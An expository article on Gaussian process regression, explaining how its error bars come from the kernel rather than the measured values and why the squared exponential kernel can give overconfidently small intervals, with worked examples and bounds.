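# Gaussian process error bars and their dependence on the choice of kernel

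## What is Gaussian process regression, and what do its error bars claim?

Gaussian process regression is a statistical method for estimating an unknown function from a limited number of measurements, which may be noisy. For every input, measured or not, it gives a prediction and a range, informally called an "error bar", in which the true value probably lies. A mining company might use it to estimate the grade of rock between a few dozen boreholes from their gold assays, and an engineer might use it to estimate the output of a day-long simulation at settings nobody has tried. Measurements alone cannot determine the function, because infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. The analyst has to add an assumption about how the function behaves between the points, and in this method the assumption is a probability distribution over functions. A fixed formula then gives the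 error bars from that distribution and the measurements.

### Origins

Geostatisticians call the method kriging, after the South African mining engineer Danie Krige. In the gold fields of the 1940s, engineers estimated the grade of a block of ore by averaging nearby core samples, then mined the blocks with the highest estimates. Those blocks tended to contain less gold than estimated. Krige explained in the early 1950s that the grade of a whole block varies less than the grade of small samples, so a high sample average should be pulled back towards the average of the deposit. In 1962 and 1963 the French engineer Georges Matheron generalised the idea by giving each sample its own weight, computed from a function of two locations that describes how their grades vary together. Cressie (1990), in *The Origins of Kriging*, credits the full spatial method to Matheron rather than to Krige. He also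 notes that the meteorologist L. S. Gandin was doing remarkably similar work in the Soviet Union at the same time, and that Wold, Kolmogorov and Wiener had derived the corresponding predictor for time series between 1938 and 1949.

Two later steps brought the method into general use. *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments* (Sacks, Welch and colleagues, 1989) applied it to simulation programs that always give the same output for the same inputs. The paper treated that output as one realisation of a random process, which gave a fast substitute for a slow program and an estimate of the substitute's uncertainty. Machine learning researchers took up the method in the 1990s, and the standard textbook on it in their field is Rasmussen and Williams's *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006).

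### A distribution over functions

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. For example, the function's values at any five inputs have a five-dimensional normal distribution. The process is fully determined by its mean function and its kernel. The mean function m(x) is the expected value at input x before any data arrive. The kernel k(x, x′), or covariance function, is the covariance between the values at x and x′. If this covariance is close to the variance at each input, the two values will nearly always be similar; if it is close to zero, knowing one value is almost no help in guessing the other. Analysts commonly set the mean to zero, often after subtracting the average measurement, so most of the modelling consists of choosing the kernel.

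A function of two inputs can serve as a kernel only if it never implies a negative variance. Under the process, a weighted sum of function values at inputs $x_i$, with weights $w_i$, has variance $\sum_i\sum_j w_i w_j k(x_i, x_j)$, so this sum must be zero or more for every choice of inputs and weights.

The kernels in everyday use mostly depend only on the distance r between the two inputs. Three of them recur throughout the literature:

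$$k_{\text{SE}}(r) = A\exp\left(-\frac{r^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

$$k_{1/2}(r) = A\exp\left(-\frac{r}{\ell}\right), \qquad k_{3/2}(r) = A\left(1+\frac{\sqrt{3}\,r}{\ell}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{\sqrt{3}\,r}{\ell}\right)$$

The top formula is the squared exponential kernel, also called the Gaussian or RBF kernel. The other two are Matérn kernels with smoothness parameter ν = 1/2 and ν = 3/2. As ν goes to infinity, the Matérn kernel approaches the squared exponential. The amplitude A is the prior variance of the function at any input. The lengthscale ℓ sets how far apart two inputs must be for the function's values there to be nearly uncorrelated. The adjustable numbers A, ℓ, ν and the variance of the measurement noise are the model's hyperparameters.

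Drawing random functions from a Gaussian process shows what its kernel assumes. *Gaussian Process Regression*, a textbook chapter by Gramacy (2020), does this by choosing 100 closely spaced inputs between 0 and 10, filling a 100 × 100 matrix with the kernel's values for every pair, and plotting one random normal vector with that covariance matrix. With the kernel exp(−r²), where r is the distance between two inputs, the plot is a gentle curve with several bumps, mostly between −2 and 2. Function values at inputs one unit apart have a correlation of about 37%, and those at inputs four units apart are practically independent.

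Curves from the three kernels look quite different. Those from the squared exponential are very smooth, with derivatives of every order. Rasmussen and Williams's chapter *Covariance Functions* gives a formula for how often such a curve, with mean zero and lengthscale ℓ, crosses zero on the way up. The average is 1/(2πℓ) times per unit of input, or about 1.6 times over ten lengthscales. Curves from the Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 have a first derivative but no second one, and look like a plausible record of a physical quantity with some fine irregularity. At ν = 1/2 the curves are continuous but so jagged that they have no slope anywhere. Once such a curve touches zero, it almost surely does so infinitely many more times within any interval after that, however short. The process with this kernel originated as a model for the velocity of a particle in Brownian motion.

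The roughness comes from the kernel's behaviour at very small distances. With A = 1 and ℓ = 1, the typical slope over a small step is the standard deviation of the function's change divided by the step length. For the squared exponential, it is 1.0 over steps of both 0.1 and 0.01. For ν = 3/2, it is 1.6 over the larger step and 1.7 over the smaller. For ν = 1/2, it rises from 4.4 to 14 and keeps growing as the step shrinks, so no derivative exists.

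### From measurements to a prediction

Suppose there are n measurements, each the function's value plus independent normal noise: $y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$, where the noise has mean zero and variance σ². Before anyone looks at the results, the measurements and the unknown value f(x) at some new input have a joint normal distribution. Conditioning on the measurements then gives the distribution of f(x). Rasmussen and Williams's chapter *Regression* offers a picture for the case without noise: generate functions from the prior, throw away every one that disagrees with the observations, and keep the rest. The survivors are draws from the posterior, the distribution after conditioning. Nobody computes it that way, since the algebra gives the answer directly. The posterior at x is normal, with mean and variance

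$$\mu(x) = m(x) + \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m})$$

$$v(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x)$$

Here **y** is the list of n measurements and **m** is the list of prior means at the measured inputs. K is the n × n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is $k(x_i, x_j)$, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The vector **k**(x) lists the n covariances between f(x) and the function's values at the measured inputs, and ⊤ means that this column is written as a row.

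The posterior mean is the prior mean plus a weighted sum of the differences between the measurements and the prior mean's predictions. The posterior variance is the prior variance minus a term that depends on where the measurements lie but not on the measured values. Kriging gives the same two formulas without assuming a normal distribution. In Cressie's derivation, they are the linear predictor with the smallest mean squared error and the size of that error, given a known mean and covariance. The assumption of normality matters in the next step, which turns the variance into a range with a probability attached.

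Because the posterior at x is normal, the central 95% of its probability lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean:

$$\mu(x) \pm 1.96\sqrt{v(x)}$$

This is a 95% credible interval, a range that contains 95% of the model's posterior probability. Authors often round 1.96 to 2. As a simple example, suppose a Gaussian process has prior mean zero and a squared exponential kernel with A = 1 and ℓ = 1, and a single noise-free measurement gave the value 1.

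| Distance from the measurement | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | exactly 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.47 | −0.04 to 1.80 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.80 | −0.95 to 2.16 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.99 | −1.81 to 2.08 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 | −1.95 to 1.97 |

Three lengthscales from the measurement, the prediction has almost returned to the prior. If the measurement has a noise variance of 0.25, the posterior mean at the measured input drops to 0.8 and the interval runs from −0.08 to 1.68, because the model attributes part of the reading to noise. This interval is for the function's value. The interval for a new noisy measurement at the same input is wider because its variance is v(x) + σ².

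With several measurements, the pattern repeats between each neighboring pair. Gramacy's example uses eight noise-free points on one period of a sine wave. The interval shrinks to zero width at each point and widens between them, a shape that practitioners compare to a string of sausages. Beyond the last point, it widens until the variance reaches its prior value, then stays at that width. The plotted band is a row of separate intervals, one for each input. A function can lie inside 95% of them and still leave the band somewhere, so the band does not have a 95% probability of containing the entire function.

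The hyperparameters affect how much of the variation in a set of points is attributed to the function and how much to noise. Rasmussen and Williams generated data from a process with lengthscale ℓ = 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then fitted the same points with two wrong lengthscales, adjusting the other hyperparameters each time. With ℓ = 0.3, the fitted noise standard deviation fell to 0.00005, so every wiggle was fitted as real variation in the function, and the error bars grew quickly away from the points. With ℓ = 3, it rose to 0.89, and the same wiggles were fitted as measurement error around a slowly changing curve.

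### Belief and frequency

A 95% credible interval can be read in two ways. One is as a degree of belief. Given the prior and the measurements, the probability that f(x) lies in the interval is 0.95. The data and the interval are fixed and f(x) is uncertain, which is how *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes credible intervals from the confidence intervals of classical statistics. Under this reading, anyone who accepts the prior and the noise model has to accept the interval too. Later observations can show that these assumptions were wrong, but not that the calculation was.

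The other meaning is a frequency called coverage, the share of repeated cases in which an interval contains the true value. A method is calibrated if its coverage equals the stated probability, so that its 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. It is overconfident if its coverage is lower. An engineer who uses the error bar to set a safety margin usually wants calibration, which depends on the world as well as on the model.

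The two meanings agree on average when the prior really is the process that generates the functions. If functions are repeatedly drawn from the Gaussian process and measured with noise of the assumed variance, each set of measurements gives a 95% interval for f(x). Among all cases with the same measurements, the functions follow the posterior distribution, by the definition of conditioning, so 95% of them pass through the interval. Since this holds for every possible set of measurements, it holds across all cases. *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters* (2004) proves this for Bayesian intervals in general, including those for models with several unknown parameters, provided the averaging runs over all of them. For a model with an uncertain lengthscale, the average must therefore include functions with different lengthscales, in the proportions that the prior assigns.

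A simulation in *Bayes factors and posterior estimation* (2022) draws each coin's probability of heads from the prior and then tosses the coin. Of the simulated coins, 104,309 produced exactly three heads, and their average probability of heads was 0.427, which approximates the posterior mean for that result. The paper adds that this kind of calibration arises only when the prior matches the process that generated the data. *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (2010) makes the same point about coverage across a series of laboratories, each studying its own unknown quantity, and describes as surprising how little introductions to Bayesian methods emphasize the property.

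Intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time on average can contain particular true values much less often. Suppose the function's value at one input has prior mean 0 and prior variance 1, and is measured once with noise variance 1. The posterior mean is half the measurement and the posterior variance is 0.5, so the 95% interval extends 1.39 to either side of the mean. If the true value is held fixed and only the measurement is repeated, the interval contains it 99.4% of the time when it is 0, 96% when it is 1, 78% when it is 2 and 41% when it is 3. The average over true values drawn from the prior is still exactly 95%, because the prior seldom produces a value as large as 3.

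When there is no noise, as in the simulations that Sacks and colleagues studied, repeating a measurement gives the same output and the same interval, so the interval contains the true value every time or never. Coverage of 95% therefore has to be counted over many inputs of one function or over many functions of the same kind. Counting over functions again requires the prior to meet its condition, which is that the kernel describes how functions of that kind actually vary.

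## Why are the error bars set by the kernel and not by the observed values?

Measurements cannot make up for a kernel that fails this condition, because the measured values **y** affect the posterior mean but not the posterior variance v(x). The variance depends only on the kernel, the noise variance and the inputs. With the hyperparameters held fixed, two data sets with different values at the same inputs give error bars of the same width. The values can affect the width only indirectly, through hyperparameters fitted to them.

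Because the error bars for a given kernel don't depend on the observed values, an engineer can compare the error bars that different sets of inputs would give and pick the best set before running any experiments. The drawback is that the results can't widen the error bars if the kernel was a poor choice.

### Conditioning a joint normal distribution

The reason lies in a property of the normal distribution. Suppose the prior mean is zero and the measurements have no noise, and let **f** be the list of the function's values at the measured inputs. The unknown value at x can be split into a weighted sum of those values and a remainder R:

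$$f(x) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{f} + R$$

Any list of weights **w** gives such a split, but the useful choice makes R uncorrelated with every value in **f**. The covariances between R and the values in **f** are **k**(x) − K**w**, which are all zero when **w** = K⁻¹**k**(x). Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so the measured values carry no information about R.

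After the measurements, the weighted sum becomes a known number, **w**ᵀ**y**, which is the posterior mean. All the remaining uncertainty about f(x) is uncertainty about R, and its variance is the same as it was beforehand:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}K^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x)$$

This is the posterior variance. If the measurements are noisy, the argument is the same except that their covariance matrix is K + σ²I instead of K.

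*Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) describes the same split geometrically, treating random variables as vectors whose squared length is their variance. The measured function values span a subspace, the posterior mean corresponds to the point in that subspace closest to f(x), and R is the perpendicular line from that point to f(x). The length of R depends on where the inputs lie and on the kernel, which sets all the angles and lengths.

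The step from zero correlation to independence requires the normal distribution. If the amplitude were itself random, a very large reading would make a large amplitude more probable, and the uncertainty at other inputs would grow. This cannot happen in a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel. Kanagawa and colleagues trace the independence to the assumption that the model is correct. They warn that it can lead to miscalibrated error bars when the model is wrong, which they say is usually the case in practice.

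### Two measurements and three kernels

Suppose an analyst measures a function without noise at x = 0 and x = 1, and models it with a Gaussian process with prior mean zero, amplitude 1 and lengthscale 1. The posterior variance depends only on the kernel's values at three distances.

| Kernel | k(0.5) | k(1) | k(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 0.8825 | 0.6065 | 0.1353 |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 0.7849 | 0.4834 | 0.1397 |
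| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | 0.6065 | 0.3679 | 0.1353 |

The matrix K has ones on the diagonal and k(1) in the other two places. At x = 0.5, both measured inputs are half a unit away, so both entries of **k**(x) equal k(0.5). By symmetry, both measurements get the weight k(0.5)/(1 + k(1)), and the variance formula simplifies to

$$v(0.5) = 1 - \frac{2\,k(0.5)^2}{1+k(1)}$$

At x = 2, the measured inputs are two units and one unit away. Inverting the 2 × 2 matrix gives

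$$v(2) = 1 - \frac{k(1)^2 + k(2)^2 - 2\,k(1)^2\,k(2)}{1-k(1)^2}$$

Putting in the numbers:

| Kernel | Variance at x = 0.5 | Standard deviation | Variance at x = 2 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 1 − 1.5576/1.6065 = 0.030 | 0.17 | 1 − 0.2866/0.6321 = 0.547 | 0.74 |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 1 − 1.2321/1.4834 = 0.169 | 0.41 | 1 − 0.1878/0.7664 = 0.755 | 0.87 |
| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | 1 − 0.7358/1.3679 = 0.462 | 0.68 | 1 − 0.1170/0.8647 = 0.865 | 0.93 |

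Midway between the measurements, the widest error bar is almost four times as wide as the narrowest. At x = 2 the difference is only about a quarter, because all three standard deviations are returning toward the prior value of 1.

Nothing so far has depended on the measured values. If both are 1, the squared exponential kernel predicts 1.10 at the midpoint, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.44. The Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2 predicts 0.89, with an interval from −0.45 to 2.22. The predictions differ by about 0.2, but an engineer who needs the function to stay above 0.5 would be reassured by the first interval and alarmed by the second, which extends well below 0.5.

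Now suppose the measured values are 100 and −100. By symmetry, all three kernels predict 0 at the midpoint. The squared exponential interval still extends only 0.34 to either side, even though the function falls by 200 over one unit of input. A straight line between the two measurements would cross the whole interval within 0.0034 units of input. Such values are practically impossible under a prior with standard deviation 1, so any sensible analyst would reject the model, but the problem does not show up in the variance.

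Extra data narrow the error bars even when they contradict the model. With only the measurement at x = 0, the squared exponential standard deviation at the midpoint is 0.47. Adding a measurement at x = 1 reduces it to 0.17, whether the value there is 0 or 100. Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, prove that an additional measurement never increases the posterior variance at any input. The posterior mean is the weighted sum of the measurements with the smallest expected squared error under the model. Giving the new measurement a weight of zero would leave that error unchanged, so the best weights cannot increase it.

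### Accurate predictions with the wrong width

It is tempting to trust the error bars of a model that predicts well. The amplitude shows why this does not follow. Write the kernel as A times a kernel with amplitude 1, and let K₁ and **k**₁(x) be the matrix and the vector for that kernel. When there is no noise and the prior mean is zero,

$$\mu(x) = A\,\mathbf{k}_1(x)^{\top}(A K_1)^{-1}\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{k}_1(x)^{\top}K_1^{-1}\mathbf{y}$$

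$$v(x) = A\left(1 - \mathbf{k}_1(x)^{\top}K_1^{-1}\mathbf{k}_1(x)\right)$$

Without noise, the amplitude A cancels from the mean and multiplies the variance. In the example with two measurements, raising A from 1 to 100 increases the squared exponential standard deviation at the midpoint from 0.17 to 1.75, and lowering it to 0.01 gives 0.017. The predictions don't change, so all three models would have the same average error on new data, although the widest error bars are 100 times as wide as the narrowest. With noise, the mean depends on the ratio of noise variance to amplitude, so multiplying both by the same number changes the error bars but not the predictions.

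*Gaussian Process Regression* illustrates this with the eight points on a sine wave from the previous section. Gramacy multiplies the measured values by five and keeps the kernel's amplitude at 1. The posterior mean still follows the true curve almost perfectly, but the true curve now leaves the 90% band near the ends of the input range. Every prediction error is five times larger while every standard deviation is unchanged, so an error that used to be half a standard deviation is now two and a half. An amplitude of 25 would restore the original ratio of error to standard deviation.

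The form of the kernel can also make the error bars wrong, not only its amplitude. Graziani and Ngom (2025), in *Kernel Model Validation*, drew a rough function from a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel (ν = 3/2), sampled it with noise, and fitted a model with a squared exponential kernel. The posterior mean stayed reasonably close to most of the 80 held-out test points, but the squared errors, scaled by the model's variances and covariances, added up to 129. For a correct model, the total would be about 80, and would reach 129 or more only about four times in 10,000. They conclude that the model would be worthless for quantifying uncertainty, and criticise the common practice of validating a Gaussian process by showing that its mean squared error on held-out data is "small". They allow that someone who needs only the predictions can perhaps get away with a naive choice of kernel.

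### The variance as a worst case

The posterior variance also has a meaning that does not involve probability. It is defined using a set of functions associated with the kernel, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. The simplest members are the curves k(·, z), obtained by fixing one input of the kernel at z and varying the other. For the squared exponential, each is a bell-shaped curve centred on z. Weighted sums of these curves, and the limits of such sums, are also members. Each member has a norm, which measures how irregular it is in a way that depends on the kernel. For a sum with weights $c_i$ and centres $z_i$, the squared norm is $\sum_i\sum_j c_i c_j k(z_i, z_j)$.

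For the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2, amplitude 1 and lengthscale 1, the norm takes a simpler form:

$$\lVert f\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(f(x)^2 + f'(x)^2\right)dx$$

Large values and steep slopes make the norm larger. The squared exponential kernel's norm penalises derivatives of every order, so its RKHS contains only infinitely differentiable functions. Karvonen and Oates note that smoother kernels generally have smaller RKHSs.

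The connection with the posterior variance comes from asking how badly a weighted sum of noise-free measurements can predict f(x) if f has a norm of at most 1. In an RKHS, the value f(x) equals the inner product of f with the curve k(·, x), so the prediction error is an inner product too:

$$f(x) - \sum_i w_i f(x_i) = \left\langle f,\; k(\cdot,x) - \sum_i w_i k(\cdot,x_i)\right\rangle$$

An inner product cannot be larger than the product of the two norms (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), and it reaches that size when the two functions are proportional. The largest possible squared error is therefore the squared norm of the function on the right, which is

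$$k(x,x) - 2\,\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{k}(x) + \mathbf{w}^{\top}K\mathbf{w}$$

The same expression gives the average squared error when f is drawn at random from the Gaussian process, so both problems have the same best weights, K⁻¹**k**(x), and the same minimum, v(x). The posterior standard deviation is therefore both the typical error for functions drawn from the prior and the largest error for functions in the RKHS with norm at most 1. For noisy measurements, Karvonen and Oates show that v(x) is the smallest possible sum of the squared worst-case error and the variance that the noise adds to the prediction, which is σ² times the sum of the squared weights.

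### Functions with a larger norm

If the true function has norm B, the noise-free bound grows in proportion:

$$|f(x) - \mu(x)| \le B\sqrt{v(x)}$$

If B is at most 1.96, the interval of 1.96 standard deviations is therefore certain to contain the true value at every input. If the norm is larger, this guarantee no longer holds, and the data may not show that the norm is too large.

In the example with two measurements and the squared exponential kernel, the worst function for the midpoint has norm 1, equals zero at both measured inputs, x = 0 and x = 1, and reaches 0.17 at x = 0.5. Any multiple of this function is also zero at both measured inputs. Multiplying it by ten therefore leaves the measurements, the prediction of 0 and the error bars unchanged, but raises the true value at the midpoint to 1.75, ten standard deviations from the prediction.

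The measurements do set a lower limit on the norm. The posterior mean is the function with the smallest norm that passes through all the points, and its norm is $\sqrt{\mathbf{y}^{\top}K^{-1}\mathbf{y}}$. For measured values of 1 and −1, this is 2.25 under the squared exponential kernel and 1.78 under the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2. The measurements set no upper limit, because adding a function that is zero at the measured inputs can raise the norm indefinitely without changing the fit at those points, so an upper limit has to come from outside knowledge.

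Choosing the amplitude A amounts to guessing that limit. Multiplying A by 100 divides the norm of every function by 10 and multiplies every posterior standard deviation by 10, so the bound B√v(x) does not change. The larger amplitude only reduces norms that were as high as 10 to at most 1.

### Functions outside the space

A function outside the RKHS has no finite norm, so the bound does not limit the error to any number of standard deviations. Suppose the true function is zero except for a triangular spike between x = 0.4 and x = 0.6 that reaches 1 at x = 0.5. Both measurements are 0, and all three kernels predict 0 at x = 0.5. The spike is in the RKHS of the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2, with a norm of about 3.2, and the error at x = 0.5 is 1.5 standard deviations, inside the 95% interval. The spike's sharp corners exclude it from the RKHS of the other two kernels. The error is 2.4 standard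 deviations for the Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 and 5.7 for the squared exponential, so both 95% intervals miss the true value.

The error bar can still cover the true value when the function is outside the space. For example, a wider triangle that rises from zero at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to zero at x = 1 has the same kind of corners, so it is also outside the space. From its two measured values, 1 and 0, the squared exponential kernel predicts 0.55 at the midpoint, where the true value is 0.5. The error is well within the error bar, although the bound does not guarantee this.

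Functions drawn from the prior also lie outside the space. Kanagawa and colleagues explain that this happens with probability one when the RKHS has infinitely many dimensions, as it does for all three kernels here. Heuristically, a draw is an infinite sum of independent random terms, each of which adds 1 on average to the squared norm, so the total grows without limit. For the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2, for example, the norm is computed from a function's slope, but the draws have no slope anywhere. Draws do typically belong to a slightly larger space that includes somewhat rougher functions.

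The two interpretations of the variance therefore apply to different functions. The 95% coverage is an average over draws from the prior, which are too rough for the worst-case bound. The bound covers smoother functions, but using it requires a known limit on their norm. A chemist with a single unknown response curve may have no good reason to think that it resembles a draw from the prior, and no way to know its norm, but the formula still gives a standard deviation for every input.

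## Why does the most popular kernel give such small error bars?

With the squared exponential kernel, the standard deviation from this formula can be tiny even at inputs far from every measurement. Karvonen and Oates argue that this kernel should therefore never be the default. They also object that a computer often cannot reliably invert the kernel's matrix K without an adjustment that changes the model. They trace both problems to the fact that the kernel allows only analytic functions.

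### Analytic functions

A function is analytic if, near every point, its Taylor series (the infinite sum built from its value and derivatives at that point) converges to the function. For the functions of the squared exponential kernel, the series converges to the function at every distance from that point. Knowing such a function exactly over any short interval would determine all its derivatives there, and therefore its values everywhere.

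Few real quantities behave like this. If the flow through a pipe is constant until a valve opens, no analytic function can describe it both before and after, because an analytic function that is constant on one interval is constant everywhere. Having derivatives of every order is a weaker condition than being analytic. The function that equals exp(−1/(1−x²)) between −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere has derivatives of every order, but nobody could infer the bump from the flat stretches on either side.

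The statistician Michael Stein criticized the kernel for this property in *Interpolation of Spatial Data* (1999), a book on kriging. He pointed out that a continuous record of such a process over any period, however short, would allow perfect prediction of its future. Rasmussen and Williams repeated his view that this is unrealistic for many physical processes, and his recommendation of Matérn kernels. But they observed that the squared exponential was probably still the most widely used kernel in their field. Karvonen and Oates think Stein's argument may not persuade practitioners, because he admitted that such continuous records are rare. Their own results apply to finite sets of measurements.

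The effect is easiest to calculate when the measurements crowd together at one place. With amplitude 1 and lengthscale 1, a draw from the squared exponential process is a random series:

$$f(x) = e^{-x^2/2}\sum_{p=0}^{\infty}\xi_p\,\frac{x^p}{\sqrt{p!}}$$

The coefficients $\xi_p$ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. In the limit, n noise-free measurements very close to x = 0 reveal the function's value and its first n − 1 derivatives there, which determine the first n coefficients. Only the later terms remain uncertain, so the posterior variance is

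$$v(x) = e^{-x^2}\sum_{p=n}^{\infty}\frac{x^{2p}}{p!}$$

The factorial eventually outgrows any power of x, so the variance goes to zero at every distance as n increases. With the Matérn kernels, the variance stays above zero. For ν = 1/2, only the nearest measurement helps to predict f(x). For ν = 3/2, the crowded measurements determine the function's value and slope at x = 0, but nothing more that helps to predict f(x).

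| Kernel and number of measurements crowded at x = 0 | Standard deviation at x = 1 | At x = 2 | At x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential, 1 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Squared exponential, 5 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Squared exponential, 10 | 0.0003 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Squared exponential, 20 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0001 | 0.03 |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2, unlimited | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Matérn, ν = 1/2, unlimited | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

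### A ceiling on the variance

Karvonen and Oates prove a limit that holds wherever the measurements lie. Take a squared exponential kernel with amplitude 1 and any n distinct inputs, measured without noise, in an interval from a to b. At every x in that interval,

$$v(x) \le 2\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,(b-a)}{\ell}\right)^{2n}\frac{1}{n!}$$

If the interval is one lengthscale long, the upper bound on the variance with n points is 2 × 2ⁿ/n!. With four points the bound is above 1, the prior variance, so it doesn't constrain the variance. It is 0.53 with five points, 0.00056 with ten and 0.00000005 with fifteen. Longer intervals need more points. Over two lengthscales, the bound is still 0.95 with 20 points but falls to 0.00001 with 30.

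Suppose an engineer takes ten noise-free measurements of the pipe's flow, all in the lower half of an interval one lengthscale long, where the flow stays at the prior mean. The model predicts the same flow for the whole interval, with a standard deviation of at most 0.024 and 95% error bars of at most ±0.05. If the valve opens in the upper half and raises the flow by 0.3, the prediction is wrong by more than 12 standard deviations.

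Because v(x) is also the smallest worst-case squared error of any weighted sum of the measurements, the worst-case squared error of any particular sum is an upper limit on it. Karvonen and Oates choose the polynomial of degree n − 1 that passes through all the points. Its error at x is the function's nth derivative at some point of the interval, divided by n! and multiplied by the distances from x to the n inputs. For a function with norm at most 1, the nth derivative is at most

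$$\ell^{-n}\sqrt{\frac{(2n)!}{2^n\,n!}}$$

With ℓ = 1 and n = 10, this is about 25,600, while 10! is about 3.6 million. On an interval of length 1, the error is therefore at most 0.007 and the variance at most 0.00005. The published formula is simpler and about ten times looser. Functions in the RKHS of a Matérn kernel have only a limited number of derivatives, so this argument fails for them once n is large enough.

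With two inputs, the squared exponential kernel can give very small error bars over a large area when the data cover only a small part of it. Karvonen and Oates place a grid of noise-free measurements on the square where both inputs lie between 1 and 2, and compute the variance over the square from −2 to 2, which is 16 times as large. They compare three kernels, each with a lengthscale of 2. For the Matérn kernels with ν = 1/2 and ν = 3/2, the variance rises quickly outside the sampled corner. For the squared exponential, it is much smaller throughout and practically zero on the neighbouring square from 0 to 1, and it shrinks over the entire area as they add points to the corner. Their bound for several inputs guarantees a variance below 0.01 everywhere in the larger square once the corner holds a 25 × 25 grid.

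The layout of the measurements matters more with several input variables than with one. If all the measurements lie on a straight line or a circle, for example, the variance at any point off that curve stays above a positive limit, however many are taken. This is because the kernel's RKHS contains the product of a bell-shaped factor and a polynomial that is zero only on the curve, and measurements on the curve give no information about this function.

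### Spectral density

The kernels differ in how much fine detail they expect. A kernel that depends only on the difference between two inputs is a mixture of cosine waves, and its spectral density gives the weight of each frequency ω in the mixture. With one input, the densities are proportional to

$$S_{\text{SE}}(\omega) \propto e^{-\ell^2\omega^2/2}, \qquad S_{\nu}(\omega) \propto \left(\frac{2\nu}{\ell^2}+\omega^2\right)^{-(\nu+1/2)}$$

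A ripple with ω = 10 repeats about every 0.63 units. For ℓ = 1, its weight relative to the weight at zero frequency is 0.01 for the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2, 0.0008 for ν = 3/2 and 2 × 10⁻²² for the squared exponential. The squared exponential therefore practically excludes fine ripples.

Differentiating a wave of frequency ω multiplies its height by ω, so high-order derivatives grow too fast unless the high frequencies have very little weight. Karvonen and Oates show that a kernel is analytic if its spectral density falls at least exponentially. The variance then goes to zero everywhere as the inputs fill any region, however small. This is true of both the squared exponential and the inverse quadratic kernel, 1/(1 + r²/ℓ²).

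For Matérn kernels, whose densities fall only as a power of ω, they prove a lower limit on the variance. If δ is the distance from x to the nearest measurement and is at most 1, then

$$v(x) \ge C\,\delta^{2\nu}$$

where the constant C does not depend on the measurements. The variance at x can approach zero only if measurements come arbitrarily close to x. The proof places a bump around x that is zero at every measured input. This bump belongs to the Matérn kernel's RKHS, so the worst-case error has to allow for it. It does not belong to the squared exponential's RKHS, since an analytic function that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere.

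Kernels with densities proportional to exp(−ρ|ω|^η), where η is between 0 and 1, lie between these cases. Karvonen and Oates call them Gevrey kernels. Their functions have derivatives of every order but are not analytic. The variance again stays positive away from the measurements, so infinite smoothness alone does not make the error bars collapse.

### Fitting the lengthscale again

Analysts rarely keep the lengthscale fixed, and shortening it increases the variance, but Karvonen and Oates argue that fitting it to the data cannot solve the problem. In their worked case, the lengthscale shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, and the upper bound on the variance falls as a power of n, as it does for a Matérn kernel. But the Matérn variance falls this fast only where the measurements become dense, while the squared exponential's bound does so over the whole interval, including parts without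 measurements. Increasing the amplitude does not help either, because it multiplies the variance everywhere by the same factor.

A much shorter lengthscale widens the error bars in a gap. With 20 measurements crowded at x = 0, the standard deviation at x = 1 is practically zero for ℓ = 1, 0.03 for ℓ = 1/3 and 0.93 for ℓ = 0.2. But the fit derives the lengthscale from how the function varies among the measurements. If the function changes slowly there, the fitted lengthscale tends to be long, even if the function changes faster in the gap. A lengthscale that varies from place to place would allow for this but would make the model more complicated.

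### Rounding errors and the nugget

Calculating the posterior requires solving equations that involve the matrix K. The condition number of K, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, is the maximum factor by which solving them can magnify small relative errors. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so a condition number near 10¹⁶ can leave no correct digits in the result.

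Two inputs 0.1 lengthscales apart give a kernel matrix with a condition number of 400 for the squared exponential kernel and 20 for the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2. Karvonen and Oates space points equally over an interval half a lengthscale long. With the squared exponential kernel, the condition number already exceeds 10¹⁶ with eight points and is at least 1.28 × 10²⁴ with 21. Matérn kernels with ν = 1/2 and ν = 3/2 are far more stable.

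When the error bars are very small, the arithmetic is also unstable. Karvonen and Oates show that the condition number of K is at least the prior variance at any input divided by the posterior variance there given the measurements at the other inputs. If seven measurements almost determine the eighth, the eighth row of K is almost a linear combination of the other seven, and the computer has to work with a difference smaller than its rounding error.

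The usual remedy is to add a small number, called a nugget, to the diagonal of K. With amplitude 1, n points and a nugget of τ, the condition number is at most (n + τ)/τ. For 100 points, a nugget of 10⁻¹⁰ limits it to about 10¹², and a nugget of 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁸. Adding a nugget is equivalent to assuming measurement noise with variance τ, even if the data come from a noiseless simulation.

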